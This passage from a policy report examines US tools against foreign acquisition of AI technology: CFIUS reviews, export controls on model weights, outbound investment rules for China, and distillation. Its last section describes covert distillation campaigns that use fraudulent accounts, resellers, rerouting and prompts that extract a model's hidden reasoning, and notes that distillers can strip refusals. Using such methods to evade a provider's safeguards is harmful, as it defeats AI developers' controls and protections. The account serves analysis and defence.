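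| Mitigation agreements for cleared or abandoned deals | 17 | 8% |
| Mitigation agreements for cleared deals only | 15 | 7% |

The middle row most likely explains Covington's figure. The denominator is also imperfect, because it counts a deal twice if the parties withdrew and refiled it. Kirkland & Ellis estimates that the 207 notices represented about 170 separate deals, which would raise the lowest rate in the table to about 9%.

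The same double counting affects the figures for China. Chinese investors filed 33 notices, more than investors from any other country, but Kirkland & Ellis estimates that these covered no more than about 15 deals. Investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada each had more deals.

The annual report does not show how many of the deals involved AI. CFIUS sorts them by industry, and AI companies could fall under software, scientific research or computing infrastructure. Notices about makers of semiconductors and other electronic components fell from 16 in 2023 to four in 2024, then rose to 17 in 2025, so the recent rise may be ordinary variation. CFIUS counted 166 filings that involved critical technology companies, nearly half of the total, but that count excludes developers that fall under the rules only because of their users' data.

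### Two orders to sell

Both prohibitions came long after the purchases had closed. One target sold a component that AI data centres need, but neither was an AI developer.

In 2024, HieFo, a Delaware company controlled by a Chinese citizen, bought a chip business from EMCORE, a New Jersey company, for about $3 million. The business made chips from indium phosphide, a material used in the lasers that carry data through optical fibres, including in data centres. On 2 January 2026, President Trump ordered HieFo to sell the business within 180 days. The Treasury said the purchase could give HieFo access to EMCORE's know-how and allow it to divert the chips from American customers. It is unclear whether HieFo has completed the sale.

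Kirkland & Ellis takes the order as a sign that CFIUS will review purchases of parts of companies as well as whole companies. The order also shows that a low price does not shield a deal from review. An AI start-up's chip design might be very valuable to a foreign military even if its market value is low.

The other target, Jupiter Systems, makes equipment for the large video walls used in control rooms. Suirui International, part of a Chinese group, bought it in 2020. In July 2025, Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter after CFIUS found a risk that someone could compromise the company's products used at military and critical infrastructure sites. Suirui did not comply, and the Justice Department sued to enforce the order. A federal court in Washington rejected the parent company's due process argument and issued a preliminary injunction to move the sale forward. The case was still in progress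 as of August 2026.

Courts usually defer to the president on national security, so Suirui's chances in court look poor. However, the order came about five years after the purchase. A forced sale can stop a foreign owner from tampering with future products, but the owner keeps what it has already learned. If the asset were a method for training AI models, five years would be long enough for the investor to use it in several generations of models.

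A president can also reverse his own decision or a predecessor's. Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025, but Trump ordered a new review and allowed the purchase under a mitigation agreement. CFIUS does not count that case among the two prohibitions because the parties had filed their notice in 2024.

### Gulf money in AI companies

Frontier developers need enormous amounts of capital, and the Gulf states have some of the largest funds in the world. Investors from the United Arab Emirates filed 61 notices with CFIUS between 2023 and 2025, almost as many as the 62 from Japan. Of these, 42 were in finance, information and services, the broad group that includes software. The law requires CFIUS to keep each filing confidential, so public information about the best-known AI cases comes from news reports and the companies themselves.

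In 2023, Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had forced Prosperity7, a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, to sell its shares in Rain AI. Rain was a small Californian chip designer that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also backed. The government did not publish its reasons.

By contrast, Cerebras, a maker of very large AI chips, announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared an investment by G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 had agreed to buy about $335 million of Cerebras's shares. The two companies filed a notice with CFIUS, then changed the deal so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares, and argued that CFIUS no longer had the power to review it.

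The change removed G42's votes but not its main source of influence, its share of Cerebras's revenue, which was 87% in the first half of 2024. A customer that large can affect what a company builds and whom it supplies without owning any shares, and CFIUS has no power over an ordinary sales contract. The government can attach conditions to chip exports, but those cover where the chips go and who uses them, not a customer's pressure on the company.

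Gulf funds have also invested directly in AI developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, took part in OpenAI's funding round in October 2024, and Qatar's sovereign fund took part in Anthropic's in September 2025. The Emirates' national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairs both MGX and G42, so MGX's business interests may be hard to separate from the government's. This does not show that either fund has sought secrets. If the stakes gave the funds no board rights, access to technical information or say in decisions, CFIUS probably had no power to review them.

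The main American worry about the Gulf has been that technology might pass through it to China. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. CFIUS can require an investor to keep technical information from third parties, but checking compliance would mean examining what happens inside a company in another country.

### Easier terms for allies

In February 2025, Trump issued the America First Investment Policy, directing CFIUS to restrict foreign adversaries' investment in strategic industries and make investment easier for allies. Allied investors are supposed to get better terms if they keep a "verifiable distance" from countries such as China. The policy also discourages long and open-ended mitigation agreements.

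This may already have affected cases about personal data. The Justice Department, which usually leads them, reported imposing conditions in only 14% of its cases in the 2025 financial year, less than half its average over the previous five years. Covington attributes the fall partly to new priorities and perhaps also to separate rules on sending Americans' data to hostile countries. A fund from an allied country that invests in a chatbot company could therefore face fewer conditions now than in 2023, even if the company holds the same data.

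The Treasury started the Known Investor Pilot Program in May 2025 to speed up reviews for frequent investors from friendly countries. These investors answer a long questionnaire about their ownership and activities before they have a deal to file, so CFIUS does not have to start each review from the beginning. The Treasury asked for public comments in February 2026 and was still considering them in August.

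Covington describe the results so far as mixed. Taking part requires a lot of time and information, and the firm has not seen faster or more predictable reviews in return. Kirkland & Ellis ask whether the programme will save work or just move it earlier. Both firms represent investors, who want shorter reviews. A more basic problem is that CFIUS must still examine the American company, however well it knows the investor, because even a trusted fund could be a serious risk if it gained access to a frontier developer's unpublished methods.

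CFIUS cleared 66% of declarations in 2025, down from 78% in 2024, and asked for a full notice in 26% of cases, up from 15%. These figures don't show a general relaxation of review, though staff shortages during the government shutdown may explain part of the change.

### Ways around a review

CFIUS reviews investments in American businesses, so a foreign company can avoid it by obtaining people or technology in other ways.

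A foreign company can make a greenfield investment, which means building a new operation from scratch. If a Chinese AI developer rents an office in San Francisco, registers a subsidiary and hires 30 engineers from American rivals, it has not acquired a business. CFIUS might be able to review the property deal if the office were close to a sensitive military site, but it could not review the hiring. The engineers would still have to obey trade secret law and export controls, but they could use their general experience in the new job.

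Under the 2020 regulations, a foreign company also does not gain control of a business by licensing important technology for making armoured vehicles that the business developed. The same applies if the company buys only a piece of software. If it also takes over the customer lists, trademarks and website, it has acquired a business.

This distinction matters in AI, where large companies have sometimes licensed a start-up's technology and hired most of its staff instead of buying it. A foreign company that did the same might still be treated as acquiring a business, because the regulations count staff, know-how and customer relationships as signs of one. CFIUS can also review an arrangement structured to evade its rules, but it would first have to learn of the arrangement and then show that avoiding review was the purpose rather than just a result.

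Loans usually fall outside the rules too, unless they come with rights that normally belong to shareholders or the borrower is about to default. So a foreign bank could lend a developer billions for a data centre without a review. If the developer then ran short of money, CFIUS could intervene before the bank took over the business, but by then the developer might have few other sources of cash.

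### Unreported deals and stretched staff

Since most filings are voluntary, CFIUS also has to look for deals that nobody reported. It searches commercial databases and news reports, and receives tips and classified intelligence. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, looked more closely at 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for nine filings. In two other cases, the parties filed after CFIUS contacted them.

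The small number of requests could mean that most unreported deals are harmless or that CFIUS overlooks dangerous ones. The published figures don't show which is true, because nobody knows how many risky deals remain hidden. Small investments in private AI start-ups are probably among the hardest to find, because the company may not announce them and the rights that would concern CFIUS, such as an observer seat, may appear only in a private contract.

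CFIUS must also check that companies obey their conditions. At the end of 2025 it was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and sets of conditions, but its staff made only 40 site visits that year, down from 79 in 2024. At that rate, a company would be visited about once every six years on average. Audits and regular reports provide some additional oversight, but an auditor who reads visitor logs may miss a conversation between an engineer and an investor at a conference.

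Covington blame the fall in visits mainly on staff losses, restrictions on travel and spending, and the growing number of other security programmes the same officials run. Kirkland & Ellis put more weight on interruptions to government funding. Both explanations are plausible, and neither firm thinks CFIUS has lost interest in enforcement. In 2025 the Treasury set up an office of scientists, engineers and data specialists to examine companies' technology, which should make it harder for a developer to play down what an investor could learn.

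Funding gaps also delay decisions, because the legal deadlines pause when the government shuts down. The gaps in late 2025 and early 2026 together paused them for more than 120 days. If CFIUS accepted a notice on 1 December 2025 and used the full 90 days, the case would normally have ended on 28 February, but the pauses would have delayed that to around 19 May. An established company can usually wait that long, but a start-up with three months of cash may have to accept worse terms from an investor whose deal does not need review.

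CFIUS still handles simpler cases fairly quickly. Excluding the pauses, it cleared 67% of deals within the 30 days for a declaration or the first 45 days for a notice. The law firm Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) also finds that clearance times generally stayed within historical averages. The delays mostly affect complicated deals that need conditions. Covington reports that some senior officials now challenge their staff's recommendations late in the process, which can force the parties to withdraw and refile just when they expected approval. A foreign stake in a frontier developer would probably be a complicated case.

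### Plans to widen the committee's powers

In its National Security Science & Technology Strategy of August 2026, the Trump administration set out plans to close some of these gaps. It wants to monitor especially risky greenfield investments, widen CFIUS's power over critical technology, and share more information across the government about unreported deals. It also told CFIUS to consider American technological leadership in its reviews, including whether a technology is available abroad and whether a deal would help American innovation.

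Parts of these plans appeared 18 months earlier in the America First Investment Policy, which promised to work with Congress on greenfield investments and on limiting adversaries' access to American talent in sensitive fields, "especially" AI. The power to "monitor" a greenfield project is weaker than the power to stop it. The government can improve information sharing without a new law, but it would almost certainly need one to gain real power over greenfield projects, because the current statute covers only acquisitions, investments and certain property deals.

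The definition of critical technology may be easier to change. The Commerce Department could add frontier models' weights or training methods to its control lists, which would make developers that hold them TID businesses. Private briefings on those methods would count as access, and many foreign investors would have to file before closing. The change would burden allied investors as well as hostile ones, and small developers that have never dealt with export law.

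Kirkland & Ellis already expect CFIUS to pay more attention to AI developers, their computing supply and their data, and to treat foreign investment in data centres as sensitive by default. This will require more staff. If Congress and the administration widen the committee's powers without adding experienced people, officials will have to divide their time among more cases, and the complicated ones are likely to wait longest.

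## Which rules stop American technology and money from building up a rival's AI?

CFIUS reviews foreign investment in American companies, while other rules cover American technology and money leaving the country. The Commerce Department controls exports. In 2025 it nearly began requiring licences to send the most powerful models' weights abroad, but weights appear to have no export control of their own. The Treasury restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies, and in October 2026 it proposed banning most of that investment.

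### The licence for model weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion rule. Most of it concerned how many advanced chips each country could buy. It also added to the export control list the weights of certain closed models, meaning models whose weights the developer keeps private.

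The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). As a rough guide, training a model of this size would take 30,000 chips a little over three months if each chip could perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and the developer got 40% of that in practice. Few models, if any, had reached the threshold when the rule came out.

The rule exempted published weights because anyone could already download them. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since a rival would gain little by obtaining them. As open-weight models improved, more closed models would have become exempt.

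*BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes a rule that let developers send controlled weights without a licence to companies based in allied and partner countries. Developers needed a licence for most other recipients, and the Commerce Department would normally refuse it. The rule also set security standards for storing weights abroad and for large foreign data centres. Companies had a year to comply with three of its security paragraphs and 120 days for most of the rest, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025).

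A licence requirement does little to prevent theft, because thieves don't apply for licences. It mainly affects lawful transfers, such as a developer storing a copy of its weights in a cheap, poorly guarded data centre overseas. But it could have helped prosecutors. Wilfully exporting a controlled item without a licence carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the exporter meant to help a foreign government. The espionage charges against Linwei Ding failed on that point. The requirement would also have let CFIUS review more foreign stakes in these models' developers.

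Trump's Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. The department told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). It objected that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Those objections were mostly about chips, but the decision also covered the rule's control on model weights.

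By early December 2026 the department did not appear to have introduced a new control on weights. More general export rules still require a developer to get a licence before sending unpublished weights to Chinese military intelligence or to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List of restricted foreign organisations. A developer could apparently send a frontier model's weights to an ordinary Chinese company without a licence, although it would have little commercial reason to.

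### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese developer that cannot buy advanced chips may be able to rent them. It can upload its code and data to a data centre in another country, train a model there and download the weights. Export law was written for transfers of goods and technology, but the rented chips stay in the data centre.

When the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion rule, it also warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a customer based in China would use their chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

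Members of Congress wanted to go further. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department explicit power over remote access to chips. In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced another bill to let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department. Gottheimer said China could avoid the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy" (IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026)).

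By August the department was planning its own rule for the autumn, aimed at Chinese companies that use advanced chips outside China (AsiaAI.FYI, *U.S. Cloud Export Controls*, 2026). By 18 November it had issued a regulation restricting China's remote access to advanced computing (Kurland, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, 2026). The regulation is too new for anyone to have measured its effects.

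Large training runs should be the easiest use of cloud computing to control, because few customers want 30,000 chips for three months and a cloud company will usually look closely at one that does. The cloud company may still struggle to find out who controls a newly registered company in Singapore. A customer that only wants to run a finished model, or train a small one, can split the work among several cloud companies so that none of them notices anything unusual.

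### What an investor brings besides money

The government's main argument for restricting American investment in China is that investors provide help that is harder to replace than money, which China already has plenty of. U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) lists greater standing, help with management, contacts with investors and talented staff, access to markets, and easier access to further funding.

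Suppose a well-known Californian fund takes a board seat at a Beijing start-up. A partner might recommend engineers to hire, introduce the founders to customers in Europe and warn them about a mistake American companies made a year earlier. The fund's name would also reassure other investors. If the partner advises American AI companies too, some of what they learn there could influence their advice in Beijing, even if they never disclose a secret. The Treasury is also concerned that the Chinese government can compel companies to share technology with its military and intelligence services.

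There is some evidence that investors' attention helps start-ups, apart from the money they provide. In a 2016 study of American start-ups, Shai Bernstein, Xavier Giroud and Richard Townsend found that when a new airline route made it quicker for venture capitalists to visit companies they had already invested in, those companies produced about 3% more patents and were somewhat more likely to go public. The effect was modest, and Chinese start-ups may depend less on foreign advisers.

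### The rules since January 2025

Biden ordered the Outbound Investment Security Program in August 2023, and it took effect on 2 January 2025. It restricts investments in Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that work on certain kinds of AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. A company based elsewhere counts as Chinese if Chinese owners hold at least half of it. The restrictions apply to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to American companies and their foreign branches, and to anyone in the United States.

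The rules cover buying shares, setting up joint ventures, building new operations in China and making some loans. The Treasury does not review each deal as CFIUS does, so investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is forbidden, allowed if they report it, or outside the rules. For AI, that depends on what the Chinese company's systems are for and how much computing it used to train them, as the law firm Pillsbury sets out in *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions* and *COINS Act Chart*.

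| Test | Investment forbidden | Investment allowed but reportable |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the AI system | Designed only for, or intended for, military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Designed for those uses among others; or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots |
| Computing used in training | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²³ operations |
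| Computing used, if trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²⁴ operations | More than 10²³ operations |

On the same assumptions as before, 10²⁵ operations would take 3,000 chips a little over three months, and 10²³ would take 100 chips about a month. The lower threshold therefore covers many fairly small developers, but the higher one does not cover some impressive models. The technical report on V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, implies that the main training run used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An American could have invested in a company whose largest model was that size, provided the investor reported the deal and the model was not meant for military or intelligence use.

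Investors have 30 days after closing a deal to report it, so the Treasury may hear about it only after the company has the money. Investors are also responsible for facts they would have discovered through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", according to U.S. Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* (2024). When the rules came out, the maximum civil fine was the greater of $368,136 or twice the value of the deal. The Treasury can also force an investor to sell.

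The rules have several exceptions. Americans may buy publicly traded shares, and they may invest up to $2 million in a pooled fund as passive partners, or more if the fund promises not to use their money for a restricted deal. The Treasury can also exempt a deal it considers to be in the national interest.

The exception for traded shares fits the theory that advice and contacts are the main problem, because a small shareholder on a stock exchange rarely offers either. But it also has the strange result that the outbound rules alone do not prevent an American fund from buying shares in MiniMax, which Anthropic accused of large-scale distillation. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

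The Treasury has announced only one penalty so far under its outbound investment program, a $200,000 fine against Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, for failing to report a legal investment. In April 2025, a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots (*Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026)). Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026) dates the decision to July 2026, though the Treasury didn't announce it until October.

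### The COINS Act and the October 2026 proposal

Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The act added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies covered, and extended the restrictions to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Venezuela no longer meets that definition, according to Stan (2026), in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*. Sanctions already stop Americans from investing in the other four, so China remains the main target, as Cleary Gottlieb points out in *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime*. The act's provisions last seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026).

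Congress left most of the technical details to the Treasury, which published its proposal on 22 October 2026. The proposal would forbid investment in any company in these countries that develops a "super intelligence system". The term comes from an executive order of 29 September in which Trump renamed AI, and a system does not have to be unusually capable to qualify. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the term would cover almost anything that runs on a model, including software agents, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones.

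The current definition of AI is also broad, covering any tool that relies even partly on a system that makes predictions or recommendations from data (Code of Federal Regulations' *AI system* (2024)). This breadth has mattered less because the tests of purpose and computing exclude most ordinary products. The proposal would drop those tests, so American investors could be barred from investing in a Chinese company that built its own software to predict demand for umbrellas.

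Rhodium Group attributes the end of the computing thresholds to the speed of technical progress, which makes it hard for any single figure to identify an advanced model. If developers still halve the computing they need every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in January 2025 would take only about 1.4 × 10²⁴ by December 2026. The Treasury could have lowered the thresholds every year instead, but investors would then have had to keep checking how much computing each model used, which Chinese companies often don't publish.

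The proposal would also make it harder for a company to escape the rules by moving. Wherever it was registered, a company would count as Chinese if its main business activities were in China or if a Chinese person could direct its management. Rhodium Group connects this change to Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and moved its legal home to Singapore. The Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the American firm Benchmark Capital's investment in Manus.

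The Treasury's proposed rule would also forbid investment in several kinds of hardware for AI data centres, such as high-bandwidth memory and optical components, and in much of biotechnology. Investors in some other technologies would still only have to report their deals, unless the company is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, in which case the rule would forbid the investment. It would exempt deals of $50,000 or less and purchases of publicly traded shares (Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*).

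The public had until 7 December 2026 to comment, and the Treasury must issue final rules by 13 March 2027. The current rules remain in force until then, and the new ones would not apply to earlier deals (Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026)).

### A fund invests in a Chinese developer

Suppose a California venture fund wants to pay $20 million for 5% of a private company in Hangzhou and take a seat on its board. The company trains general-purpose language models and sells them to businesses. Its largest model used 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and it does not intend any of its systems for military or intelligence use.

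Under the current rules, the fund would first ask the company about its customers, its plans and the computing it used. It would keep records of the answers and try to get written assurances. Because the model is between the two thresholds, the fund could then close the deal and report it within 30 days. Under the October proposal, it could not invest without an exemption.

| Change to the deal | Current rules | October 2026 proposal |
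|---|---|---|
| The largest model used 2 × 10²⁵ operations | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The company makes only a small shopping assistant, trained with 10²² operations | Outside the rules | Forbidden |
| The fund buys the shares on a stock exchange and gets no special rights | Allowed | Allowed |
| A Singaporean fund invests, and an American partner there directs the deal | Allowed | The partner must stay out of it |

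The proposal would cover even the small shopping assistant, which few people would consider a military risk. The Singaporean fund could still invest if its American partner took no part in the decision, but the start-up would lose that partner's help.

### Objections and the evidence so far

The most common objection to the investment restrictions is that other investors will replace the Americans. A 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that American investors took part in about 17% of investment deals in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, so most deals went ahead without them even before the restrictions. The deals that included Americans raised 37% of the money, but that figure includes an unknown share from their co-investors.

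More recent cases also suggest that the larger Chinese developers can find funding despite the rules. DeepSeek built its early models with money from its founder's hedge fund. MiniMax and Z.ai each raised more than $500 million when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Any effect the rules have is probably greater on young start-ups, which need advice and introductions more than established companies do.

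The objection would be weaker if allied governments adopted similar rules. Congress told the administration to work towards this, and Rhodium Group expects the administration to put pressure on trading partners. In the meantime, some foreign funds and other companies may avoid promoting Americans, because under the proposal an American executive at a foreign company would have to report personally to the Treasury on any reportable deal they knowingly direct.

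A ban could also reduce what the US government knows about Chinese AI. The Treasury received about 100 reports of AI and semiconductor investments in the programme's first 21 months, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). Reports on private AI deals would mostly stop if the deals became illegal. American directors would also leave the boards of Chinese companies over time, and the government would lose a source of informal knowledge about those companies' plans.

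This loss of information is probably tolerable. Fewer than five reports a month cannot give a very full picture of Chinese AI, and the intelligence agencies have other ways of following it. A director also brings knowledge into the company as well as out of it, and has more reason to help the company succeed than to help Washington understand it. Still, the Treasury could have kept the reporting requirement for small, low-risk systems and banned only the rest.

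Investors also face compliance costs. The Treasury does not publish a list of restricted companies, so each investor has to investigate for itself. The COINS Act allows the department to create a public database but doesn't require one. Jason Chipman of the law firm WilmerHale told the Associated Press that investors will need "more substantial compliance programs". A flat ban on AI deals would remove some of the work, because a fund would no longer have to establish how much computing a model used. But the fund would have to look harder at who really directs a company that claims to have left China.

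Sanctions and export controls do not deal well with general advice, though the Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that some critics thought these existing tools made the programme unnecessary from the start. An American investor who explains how to recruit a research team has not exported any controlled technology. Sanctions target particular companies, so they come too late to stop advice to a company that is still too small for anyone in Washington to have noticed.

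It is difficult to tell whether the investment rules have slowed Chinese AI. American venture investment in China fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to the data company PitchBook. That was before Biden signed his order, and China's crackdown on its own technology companies was one likely reason. Because investment was already falling, a further drop after January 2025 would not by itself show that the rules worked. The number of reported deals does not show this either, because nobody knows how many others investors abandoned or failed to report.

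Model weights are much harder for customs officers to intercept than chips because they can fit on a portable drive, and a single leaked copy can be duplicated any number of times. A licence requirement would therefore work only if developers also protected their weights well enough to prevent theft. The security standards in the AI Diffusion rule may have been more useful than the licence itself, but they applied to weights held abroad and would not have protected the copies developers keep in the United States.

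## Is distillation theft, and what can a government do about it?

A rival that cannot get a model's weights can still train its own model on that model's answers, a practice called distillation. US law probably does not treat this as theft in the way it treats copying a secret file. But distillation often breaks the developer's terms of service, and some of the deception companies use to hide it may be criminal. The Trump administration has publicly accused six Chinese companies of distillation but has done little so far to punish them.

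### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing software. It first assembles a large set of problems. Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that the set usually has around a million problems, and that finding good ones is often the hardest part. The company then sends the problems to a stronger model, checks the answers, for instance by running the code, and saves the good ones. Finally, it trains its own model to predict the saved text piece by piece, until the model gives similar answers to similar problems. Developers call this last step supervised fine-tuning.

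The most useful material for distillation is the step-by-step reasoning the stronger model produces before an answer, because it contains the method as well as the result. Many American developers therefore hide it. A distiller can try to get around this by asking the model to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek did this with Claude.

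A stronger model can also write practice problems, filter errors out of training data, or grade another model's attempts, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Grades matter in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many problems and the training favours whatever led to success. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large program has been correctly converted into another programming language. Lambert doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest American models in this way on any scale, because it would cost too much and help too little.

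Distillation works well for skills with checkable answers. In its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving the same mid-sized open-weight model. The model scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems after fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by R1, but only 47% after large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher.

Broad knowledge transfers less well. In a 2023 study at the University of California, Berkeley, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged these models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving showed little improvement outside the topics the training answers covered. The models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. Distillation also doesn't reveal how the developer built the stronger model or how to run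 it cheaply. It doesn't reliably carry over the safeguards either, because a distiller can delete every refusal from the training data.

### Permitted, forbidden and covert uses

Much distillation is legitimate. Developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells customers a distillation tool. Companies also distil open-weight models whose licences allow it. Nvidia's recent Nemotron models draw heavily on Chinese ones, according to Lambert's *The distillation panic*, published by Interconnects.

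OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, but Lambert writes that they have rarely enforced this rule. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, Musk replied, "Partly." Lambert's employer, the Allen Institute for AI, has used both open and closed models to train its Olmo models, so he has a stake in how strictly the government treats distillation.

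Covert distillation uses the same training method but adds false accounts, intermediaries or tricks that extract hidden reasoning. Lambert would call this "jailbreaking or abuse" and drop the term "distillation attack", which he fears will make ordinary research look criminal. His distinction is useful but leaves out nationality rules. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese developer cannot lawfully buy the access that an American start-up gets with a credit card, even if both want it for the same purpose.

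### The companies' disclosures

Anthropic's disclosure of 23 February 2026 is the most detailed. The company found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It based the attribution on internet addresses, shared payment methods and data attached to the requests. In DeepSeek's case, it traced that data to particular researchers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

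Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had sent a memo to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to CNAS's summary, OpenAI saw evasion methods change in response to its new protections and described a "maturing ecosystem". Google reported that a single campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to extract reasoning, but it did not name the company responsible.

The accounts in these campaigns often come from resellers that Chinese customers call transfer stations. These services buy or steal access to American models, resell it, and route requests through servers in places such as Hong Kong and Singapore. Their customers include ordinary programmers and translators, whose requests help hide the distillation. CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude access had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Another reseller, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts as a business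 expense.

### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They allege that six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

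| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic counted by February 2026 | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Trained R1 and V3 on American models' outputs |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Improved the reasoning and coding of M2 |
| Alibaba | Not named | Improved its models' coding and customer service |
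| StepFun | Not named | Improved the coding and agent functions of Step 4 |
| Z.ai | Not named | Extracted billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data |

The agencies describe companies that share premium subscriptions among teams of developers, strip identifying data from requests, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. The agencies advise American developers to look for unusual patterns across accounts, such as new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage. They also recommend that developers subtly change their answers to suspected distillers and share information with other developers, cloud companies and resellers.

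Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed, and two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but their dates would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose licence permits this kind of use.

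The agencies also say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offer no direct evidence of state direction, which would be a much stronger claim than awareness.

The main accusation is still credible, because Anthropic could see the requests on its own servers. The advisory is only partly independent evidence, because the agencies drew in part on companies' disclosures. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and favours strict limits on chip exports to China, so it has a reason to emphasise the threat.

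China's embassy in Washington called an earlier American accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. On 9 September, the Chinese Commerce Ministry replied that the advisory had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet. The ministry is right about the technique, and the American agencies agree that it has legitimate uses. But that does not explain why a company would need thousands of false accounts.

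### Why theft is hard to prove

A developer's simplest claim is breach of contract, but the party that accepted the terms may be a reseller in Hong Kong that has since dissolved. Even if the developer can identify the company behind the reseller, it must prove its losses from the distillation and then collect the money in China. American courts may also refuse to enforce some of these terms. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that had copied public posts. He reasoned that X could not use its terms of service to create a private version of copyright law.

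Copyright offers little help. It protects works by human authors, as a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in 2025, so an answer that a model wrote by itself usually has no copyright to infringe. OpenAI and Anthropic also give customers whatever rights exist in the answers. A copyright claim would be awkward for either company because authors and artists are suing AI companies for training on their work without permission, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes, and the companies have defended such training as lawful.

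A trade secret claim is difficult because a developer sells its model's answers to millions of people, and rivals may lawfully study those answers as they would any other product. The developer has a better argument when a rival extracts hidden reasoning, which the developer tries to keep from customers. It also has a better argument when a rival gained access by lying, because the federal statute counts misrepresentation as an improper way of acquiring a secret.

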